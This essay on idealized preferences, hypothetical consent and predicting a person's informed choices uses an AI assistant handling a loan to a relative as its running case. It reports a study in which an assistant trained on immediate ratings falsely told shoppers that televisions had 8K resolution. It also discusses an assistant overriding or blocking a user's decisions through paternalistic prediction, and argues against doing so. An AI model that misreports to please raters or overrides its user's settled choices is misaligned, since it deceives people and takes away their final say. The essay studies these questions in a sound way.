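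Advice also preserves reasons that disappear as a person learns more. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses Sobel's example of a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want to taste again. An advisor who has tried it has no reason to eat it again, but can still recommend it to someone who hasn't. Robertson also doubts that an advisor has to know everything, since knowing the relevant facts may be enough.

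We still have to word the question carefully. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes someone whose strongest desire is to die if they ever become less intelligent than they used to be. Their much cleverer advisor shares this desire. If we ask what the advisor would want if they came to be in the actual person's condition, the answer is death, because the advisor would have become less intelligent. But the actual person hasn't declined. The post's preferred solution is to have the advisor suppose that they are, and always have been, the actual person. Likewise, the informed Ana should advise someone who has never had her extra knowledge, rather than imagine losing it.

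### What an advisor can justify

An advisor might know what would be best for someone but have no way to convince them. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that this limits what the advisor can reasonably want for them.

Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. His advisor wants him to stop wanting it. But if the desire vanished without his learning anything, he couldn't understand why his mind had changed. Shemmer thinks a reasonable advisor wouldn't normally want that for him. If we instead imagine the man with all the advisor's information, he becomes the advisor, and we lose Railton's distinction between the two. Shemmer therefore concludes that an advisor should want for someone only what it would be rational for them to want on learning of the advice. What it would be rational for them to want depends on whether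 the advisor could justify the advice to them, or to somebody they have good reason to trust.

The petrol advice passes, because someone could show the man what is in the glass and he already wants to stay alive. But an advisor who has come to prefer vanilla ice cream can't justify that preference to someone who has only tasted chocolate, unless it serves some goal the person already has. Nobody could check an advisor's claim that mango gives exactly the delight the person is looking for.

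Shemmer's most awkward case for Railton involves a man in the mood for an action film. His advisor knows that the new Bond film will leave him wishing he had seen a drama. The Bond film is a good action film, so nothing he could learn beforehand would require him to change his mind. Most of us would say the drama would have been better for him, but on Shemmer's reading of Railton, the advisor can't reasonably want him to choose it. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either Railton's theory or our intuition.

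This is a serious problem for a theory of well-being, but the same limit makes sense for an AI system. If Ana's assistant couldn't give a reason that she or an accountant she trusts could assess, she would have to take its advice on faith. The assistant may also have evidence that Shemmer's advisor lacks. If the man walked out of his last five action films, the assistant can remind him of that. This gives him a reason to choose the drama only if he wants to enjoy his evening, which he probably does.

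### When hypothetical consent matters

Even good advice doesn't have the effect of consent. When Ana agrees to a transfer, she permits her assistant to do something it otherwise shouldn't. Rawls defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances.

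Enoch also considers the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for an act. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake, because she wants to live. Her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch replies that the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, love of her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. It may be enough that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

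Enoch, whose earlier paper challenged idealizing theories of value, gives hypothetical consent a qualified defence. He asks why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. He finds that actual consent serves two purposes, *nonalienation* (people's lives reflect their own deep commitments) and *sovereignty* (people have the final say over certain matters).

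Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One would refuse because of her Christian Science faith, which is central to who she is. The other would refuse because he is terrified of needles, a fear he wishes he didn't have. Enoch thinks a doctor may give the man the transfusion but is unsure about the woman, because treating her would go against commitments she identifies with. The patients' predicted answers can't explain this difference, since both would say no.

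Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes protect people from alienation but can't replace their sovereignty, meaning their final say. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk and still wants the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it is his dinner, so what he would have said under other conditions doesn't matter.

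Suppose Ana resolved years ago never to lend money to relatives again, but would give in if her nephew asked. An AI that respects her commitments may need to do more than predict her answer to him. Enoch considers a similar case, in which an unconscious Christian Scientist would, if awake, be frightened into asking for a blood transfusion. He finds no clear answer, and suggests that both the commitment and the predicted request matter.

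Even a reliable prediction that someone would agree doesn't remove the need to ask. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Ana might likewise resent a decision about her savings made without asking her, even if she would have agreed to it.

### Silence, ignorance and refusal

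Sometimes the actual person hasn't expressed a view. If Ana is under anaesthetic when her gas bill falls due, her assistant can pay it because she would almost certainly want it to, and paying doesn't overrule any decision she has made.

At other times, the person chooses without knowing an important fact. Enoch describes someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who doesn't share their language and has to wait for an interpreter. The bystander may be justified in holding them back, because they would change their plans if they knew the bridge was unsafe. But the bystander no longer has that justification once the interpreter has explained the danger. Similarly, if Ana tells her assistant to send the money before she has seen the debts, it can hold the payment long enough to tell her about them.

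Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous. If that is right, the assistant can't defend the delay by saying that Ana's instruction wasn't really her own, but it can still say that she would want to know about the debts and that waiting until breakfast would do her little harm.

But once Ana has read the accounts, slept on them and said no, her refusal settles what her assistant may do with her savings. Even if it is 95% sure that another month's thought would change her mind, it shouldn't send the money. The same applies if she says yes. An assistant that kept her money from her nephew because a wiser Ana would refuse would be treating her as Enoch's daughter treats him.

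We could try to build this into the hypothetical by asking whether the ideal advisor would want something done *even though the actual person has refused*. Enoch thinks that in the case of sex the advisor would say no, because people care so much about having the final say. He is less sure about other matters. An informed Ana might want her assistant to ignore her if she refuses, out of irritation, to pay a small bill. So her right to refuse can't rest entirely on what her advisor would say.

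### Norms that everyone could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to rely less on predictions about individuals. They think informed preferences can account for people changing their minds because they learn something. But people's values also drift, and people sometimes take up a new way of life, without becoming better informed. In those cases, appealing to informed preferences doesn't settle whether an AI should serve the person's earlier preferences or their later ones.

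They also argue that developers already use standards other than preference, whatever they call them. Raters who judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful aren't reporting what they want for themselves. They think a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit that it is unsure what people want, and help them with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It would let people's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help them harm others. If Ana could reasonably lend either a tenth of her savings or most of them, the assistant would explain both options and let her choose.

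Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should be able to justify these negotiated standards to each person with a stake, "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". In their example, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up users' preferences would favour such a model, but a negotiated standard might let copyright holders veto it. One defence they offer of this policy is that everyone would prefer it on reflection, once they understood its costs and benefits. This defence relies on an idealized endorsement by humanity rather than by Ana.

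Actual negotiations can't easily replace hypothetical ones. Southwood argues that no real agreement is inclusive, informed and rational enough to be the basis of morality, which is why most philosophers who base morality on agreement use a hypothetical one. AI standards have a narrower purpose than morality, so a real but imperfect negotiation could still give them some authority. But if a developer says only that everyone *would* accept its rules, Dworkin's objection applies. Enoch adds that a government could suit everyone's deepest commitments and still be a dictatorship.

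Appeals to imagined agreements can also commit the conditional fallacy. Suikkanen argues that perfectly rational negotiators would never coerce each other and so would see no need for a rule against coercion. Southwood doubts this, because such a rule could express the negotiators' values and discourage people from changing for the worse. But Southwood thinks the negotiators might well agree to settle every conflict by long, inclusive discussion, which real people often don't have time for. For an assistant, that could mean discussing each family loan with everyone affected until they all agreed.

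We can't have the ideal negotiators agree on rules for us, because an agreement is a decision, and only we can decide how we will live. Southwood suggests that they agree on the rules they would live by *if they were like us*. This may lead them to make too many allowances for our faults, which he calls the *concessional fallacy*. For example, they might require no warnings about risky transfers because users usually click past them. Southwood answers that people who ignore a rule now might follow it if they had really agreed to it. He also allows for fallback rules that apply when someone breaks the main one. For example, an assistant could hold a transfer overnight if the user skips the warning.

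People can object to published norms before they take effect, which gives these norms an advantage over private predictions. Ana can read that her assistant holds large transfers to relatives overnight and complain that this is too cautious. She would find it much harder to challenge the assistant's model of a better-informed Ana. But the assistant still has to learn about her, because the norms don't specify which facts or options matter most to her.

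### Leaving the decision to Ana

As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could predict what an informed Ana would want and use that prediction to choose what to tell her and what to propose, while the actual Ana keeps a veto. If the assistant wrongly predicts that she would lend a tenth, she can correct it before any money moves. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that accounts of patient choice focus too much on the act of choosing, because having the opportunity to choose can itself be valuable. Ana could therefore have good reason to want a veto even if she accepted every suggestion for a year.

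However, a veto gives Ana no control over options the assistant never mentions. She should be able to ask what it left out and suggest alternatives. It should also give her reasons she can check, such as a claim about the debts. If it said only that a better-informed Ana would agree, she would have no way to dispute that.

Repeated proposals can also undermine a veto. If Ana had a one-in-five chance of agreeing each evening, independent of her other answers, an assistant that asked her on five evenings would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one yes. Her refusal should therefore stand until she raises the subject again or something important changes, such as the business publishing new accounts.

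A veto only lets Ana stop the assistant from acting. She also needs to be able to overrule the assistant when it doesn't act. Otherwise, it could block her informed decision to lend the money by never sending it.

### When a veto isn't enough

In an emergency, there may be no time to ask. If a thief starts emptying Ana's account at three in the morning, the assistant should freeze it and tell her when she wakes. She would almost certainly approve, and she can reverse the freeze if she doesn't.

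Making the loan while Ana was unconscious would be harder to justify than a transfusion, even if her nephew's creditors would close the business that day. A transfusion keeps a patient alive to make her own decisions later, but the loan could leave Ana with far fewer choices. Unless she had authorized it in advance, the assistant should ask the creditors for more time and contact anyone with legal authority to act for her.

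If Ana has lost the capacity to understand the loan, her yes or no can't settle the matter in the same way, and what she would have endorsed matters more. Section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act reflects this by requiring others to consider the values that would have influenced her. But somebody other than the assistant should decide whether she has lost capacity. Her objections still matter, because forcing something on a frightened person can harm them even if they once would have agreed to it.

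The veto is least reliable when someone else's influence over the person is already established. If Ana's nephew has taught her over many years to defer to him, she may use her veto exactly as he would like. More information may not help, because she may interpret it as he has taught her to. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the thought that consent is extremely important but also often suspicious, then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options.

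It would be dangerous to let the assistant ignore Ana's veto whenever it suspected that someone had manipulated her. It could treat any disagreement as evidence of manipulation, even if she had been deferring to the assistant and was only now thinking for herself. In his 2017 paper, Enoch warns that we may not want the state deciding which of its citizens' commitments are deep. We should worry for similar reasons about a company making that judgment through an assistant that advises millions of people.

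Suspicion should therefore justify only steps that leave the decision with Ana. Suppose she asks her assistant to send her nephew most of her savings, but it predicts that without his influence she would lend him only a tenth. The assistant should suggest the smaller loan, explain why, and briefly hold the payment while it takes the precautions it would take for any large transfer to someone close to her. If she understands the risk and still wants to send most of the money, the assistant should send it, even if it still suspects her nephew's influence. It should leave any decision to set the loan aside to a court.

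## Estimating what a person would endorse

Ana's assistant can put the debts into the hypothetical and keep her nephew out of it, but it still has to work out what she would then say. It has years of her messages and payments, but even a complete record of her behaviour wouldn't be enough, because the assistant can't separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make by looking at behaviour alone.

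### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose Ana lends money whenever her nephew asks in person and refuses whenever he asks by letter. At least five explanations fit.

| What Ana wants | How well she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To help her nephew | Badly when he writes, because she forgets how much he needs the money unless she sees him |
| To keep her savings | Badly when he visits, because she gives in to pressure |
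| Exactly what she does each time | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what she does each time | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She acts from habit and would do the same whatever she wanted |

The first two explanations differ on which of her choices are mistakes, so they support opposite decisions about the loan. The other three are absurd, but they fit her behaviour just as well.

This problem is completely general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour π and contains all the person's biases and errors:

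p(R) = π

The learner has only the policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. For any reward function *R*, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore *R* altogether. The proof assumes the learner already has all of π, so watching Ana for longer wouldn't help.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of ambiguity, favours the absurd ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplest explanation as the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Once a program describes Ana's behaviour, adding that she wants exactly that takes hardly any extra code. A program in which she gives in to pressure also has to specify how much pressure, from whom and over what sums. Even if we found the right explanation, we could reverse both her wants and her planner and get the same behaviour from a program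 of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanations are longer, but the argument is convincing because psychologists have spent decades cataloguing human errors and haven't finished.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, and his confident play suggests that he does. She matches his bet. She might want the money and think, given the odds, that he doesn't have the cards, or she might think from his manner that he does and want to charm him by letting him win. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know what the program's variables stood for, and in a human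 brain we would first have to find the variables.

People often agree in how they interpret each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we couldn't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. A learner needs some of these *normative assumptions* too, and admissible conditions can supply them. If we decide that Ana's answers count when her nephew is away but not when he is in the kitchen, we have told the learner to prefer the second explanation in the table to the first.

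Developers who use the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula without thinking about error still assume that people's mistakes are random, and more likely when two options are close in value. If Ana gives in and lends to her nephew nine times out of ten, the formula puts lending about 2.2 points ahead of refusing, because it cannot represent someone who reliably does what she would rather not do.

### How well relatives predict

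Relatives share assumptions with a patient and have known the patient for years. Most American states tell them to choose what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies of how well relatives and other representatives, known as surrogates, predict that choice. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were correct 68% of the time.

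The patients in these studies could answer for themselves. Researchers described a situation, such as being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine, and asked the patient whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped. They separately asked the surrogate to guess the patient's answer (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors guessed even less accurately than surrogates.

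Results vary widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. In one study it covers, surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher, so some kinds of conversation may help.

People also overestimate how well they know each other. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed a survey of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who had partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about end-of-life medical treatment rather well or very well. On average, they correctly answered 1.9 out of three questions about those wishes, though the more confident ones did somewhat better.

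Even a high accuracy rate can mean very little when almost all patients want the same treatment. In a 2013 study of stroke scenarios, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was no higher than 0.18 in any of the four scenarios.

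### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule that used no information about the individual patient could match the surrogates' accuracy. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and not otherwise. In the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

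In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, then use the patterns to predict what a particular patient would choose.

Researchers have now built a first version with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues used. Its three models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than people's partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. In Meier and colleagues'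 smaller sample, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so always guessing yes would have been right about 63% of the time. If the proportion was similar in the larger sample, the best model was only about seven percentage points more accurate than always guessing yes.

Language models can also predict a person's choices from earlier ones. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave 28 of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments to GPT-4, which predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five earlier choices, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. In the same group's study of kidney transplants, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, GPT-4 predicted a choice between two kidneys with 75.5% accuracy from one earlier choice and 80.0% from five.

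However, the patients in both studies were artificial. The researchers generated them from real patients' answers, using a statistical model of those answers in the kidney study. Artificial patients may well be more regular than real ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is less encouraging. It found that showing language models 20 of a respondent's decisions about which patient should get a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that respondent's other decisions. Yet a small neural network fitted to the same examples was right about 82% of the time when respondents had to choose, and 76% when they could remain undecided. The examples therefore contained useful evidence about the respondent that the language models didn't use.

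### Simulating one person

Several research groups have built *digital twins*, language models that are given a lot of information about a real person and designed to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then invited these people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and gave the twins the same questions.

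Peng and colleagues measured how close each prediction was to the person's answer. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. They also measured the correlation between predictions and answers across people, which shows how well the twins captured how people differ.

| Basis of the prediction | Average closeness | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
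| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With the hundreds of extra answers, the twins' predictions captured differences between people slightly better, but were no closer to each person's answers than predictions based on demographic facts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar result for predictions of personality scores. Many models had a low average error simply because their predictions stayed near the typical score.

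Interviews may give better results. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of more than 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these simulations scored 0.83 on a general social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added, while simulations that used only demographic facts scored 0.74. The interview-based simulations scored 0.66 on economic games.

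The 83% and 86% scores are each simulation's accuracy divided by how often the person repeated their own answers two weeks later, so they aren't the share of answers the simulations got right. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives both the raw and the adjusted accuracy for an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used. The twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of people's own consistency, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

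Researchers are still improving these methods. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a language model exactly predicted 62.3% of answers when given a learned summary of a person's survey history and 57.3% when given the whole history. Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) compared simulations of survey panel members with those members' later answers. The simulations did worst on subjective questions and unusual answers. Ana's decision is highly personal, and if she would rather live in one room than see her nephew go bankrupt, her answer may be unusual.

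### Accurate about which Ana?

All these tests compare predictions with answers that people actually gave, so none measures how well a predictor estimates an idealized endorsement. If the assistant had a perfect simulation of Ana as she is tonight, it would correctly predict that she wants to send the money.

We could tell the simulation that it has slept well and read the accounts, but its accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't show that it responds as Ana would if she had done both. Peng and colleagues also found that twins tend to be more rational than the people they represent. Nobody chose which of a person's habits to remove, so a more rational simulation of Ana might have lost some of her generosity along with her errors.

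Medicine has a similar difficulty. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train language models on data about individual patients, but accept that nobody can fully check the predictions. An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed. They suggest testing predictors on the hypothetical choices of people who can still decide and, where possible, on people questioned shortly before losing capacity. An early prototype from the National University of Singapore, described in *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. The system is also meant to help users deliberate, so if participants saw its suggestions before answering, persuasion could explain some of that agreement.

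Ana is in a better position than these patients, because her assistant can make much of the hypothetical real.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

People can judge advice better if they know what happens when they follow it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that training on immediate ratings rewards an assistant for raising people's hopes. In their alternative, *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what the person would do next and how it would turn out, and the rater sees this before rating the advice. The simulation may be wrong, but the simulated outcome of a purchase doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant can't improve its rating by promising more.

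Liang and colleagues trained some shopping assistants on immediate ratings and others on ratings given with hindsight, using a language model to play the customers and raters. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistants could see that none of the three on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

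They then tested the two assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
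|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that failed the requirement had a value of −1, buying nothing 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product 1. People's first ratings barely indicated which assistant had served them better.

The researchers told people what to want, though, so this experiment can't show whether hindsight would help someone decide what matters to them. People who bought nothing also never learned what they had missed, so they couldn't penalize an assistant for being too cautious in their second ratings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

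The loan is such a decision. If the assistant showed Ana one simulated year in which the business failed, she would probably react to that failure, much as injured patients do in court. The assistant should instead show her a fair sample. If three in ten similar businesses fail within a year, she could read ten short accounts of the year after the loan, three of them ending in failure, and ten of the year after a refusal.

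### Adding facts one at a time, and asking again

The assistant could also use *staged disclosure*, in which it asks for a decision, reveals a fact and asks again. If Ana would lend most of her savings before seeing the debts but only a tenth afterwards, the assistant has observed the effect of that information instead of guessing it.

Some people will stick to their first answer because they don't want to seem inconsistent. Developers could allow for this by showing the facts to a randomly chosen half of their users before asking them anything. The difference between the two halves would show how much the information changes people's decisions. The informed half's answers would also train a predictor of informed choices better than ordinary ratings would.

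People can also review predictions in advance. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor could draft someone's instructions for future medical care, which the person would then correct while still able to. Ana could do the same with a page of predictions about loans to relatives. She might approve "up to £500 without asking" and cross out the rest. Whatever she left on the page would be her own instructions, though it wouldn't cover every case.

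Asking a person the same question again later shows how far to rely on a single answer. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Answers in the kidney experiments also varied between sessions. If Ana gives the same answer on a good morning and again three days later, the assistant has better evidence than either answer gives alone. It should arrange the second conversation with her beforehand, so that asking again doesn't become a way of wearing her down.

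### Whether to send the money

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that Ana would endorse the loan if she were informed. It consults a predictor that is right 70% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the prediction is yes.

Imagine 100 people in Ana's position. If informed, 60 of them would endorse the loan, and the predictor correctly answers yes for 42 of those. It also wrongly answers yes for 12 of the other 40. So 42 of its 54 yes answers are right:

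P(endorses | predicted yes) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

Now suppose that a wrong loan would cost five times what a right one would gain. If a right loan is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −5, and *p* is the probability that she would endorse the loan, the expected value of sending the money is

p − 5(1 − p)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. At 0.78 it is about −0.33, so the assistant shouldn't send the money based on the prediction.

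The assistant can do better by showing Ana the debts and asking her. If her informed answer is reliable, the assistant sends the money only when she endorses the loan, and the expected value is about 0.78 minus whatever is lost to the delay, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Asking is the best choice unless the delay would use up more than three-quarters of the gain from a loan she would endorse. If the assistant can't reach her, it should keep the money where it is.

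If the assistant had started from a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same prediction would have raised it to about 0.84, just enough to justify sending most of Ana's savings. It is hard to imagine anyone estimating the starting probability that precisely.

The predictor may be less than 70% accurate about people's informed answers if researchers measured its accuracy on their ordinary ones. At 60% accuracy, a predicted yes would raise the probability only to 0.69. A predictor with 70% overall accuracy also may not be equally accurate for people who would say yes and people who would say no. If 70% of people would say yes, a program that always predicted yes would be right 70% of the time, but the assistant would learn nothing about Ana from its prediction.

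The assistant could also count the same evidence twice. If it got the 0.6 from what people of Ana's age and income usually decide, and the predictor also relies on her age and income, the prediction adds little and the probability should stay close to 0.6. The results from digital twins suggest this could easily happen, even with a predictor that has read all her messages.

With the same starting probability, a predictor that was right 77% of the time in both directions would reach the threshold. But the assistant would still rely on an estimate when it could have Ana's own answer by breakfast. It should write down its prediction, show Ana the debts and then ask her. If it does this for each large decision, its records will gradually show how often it correctly predicts her informed answers.
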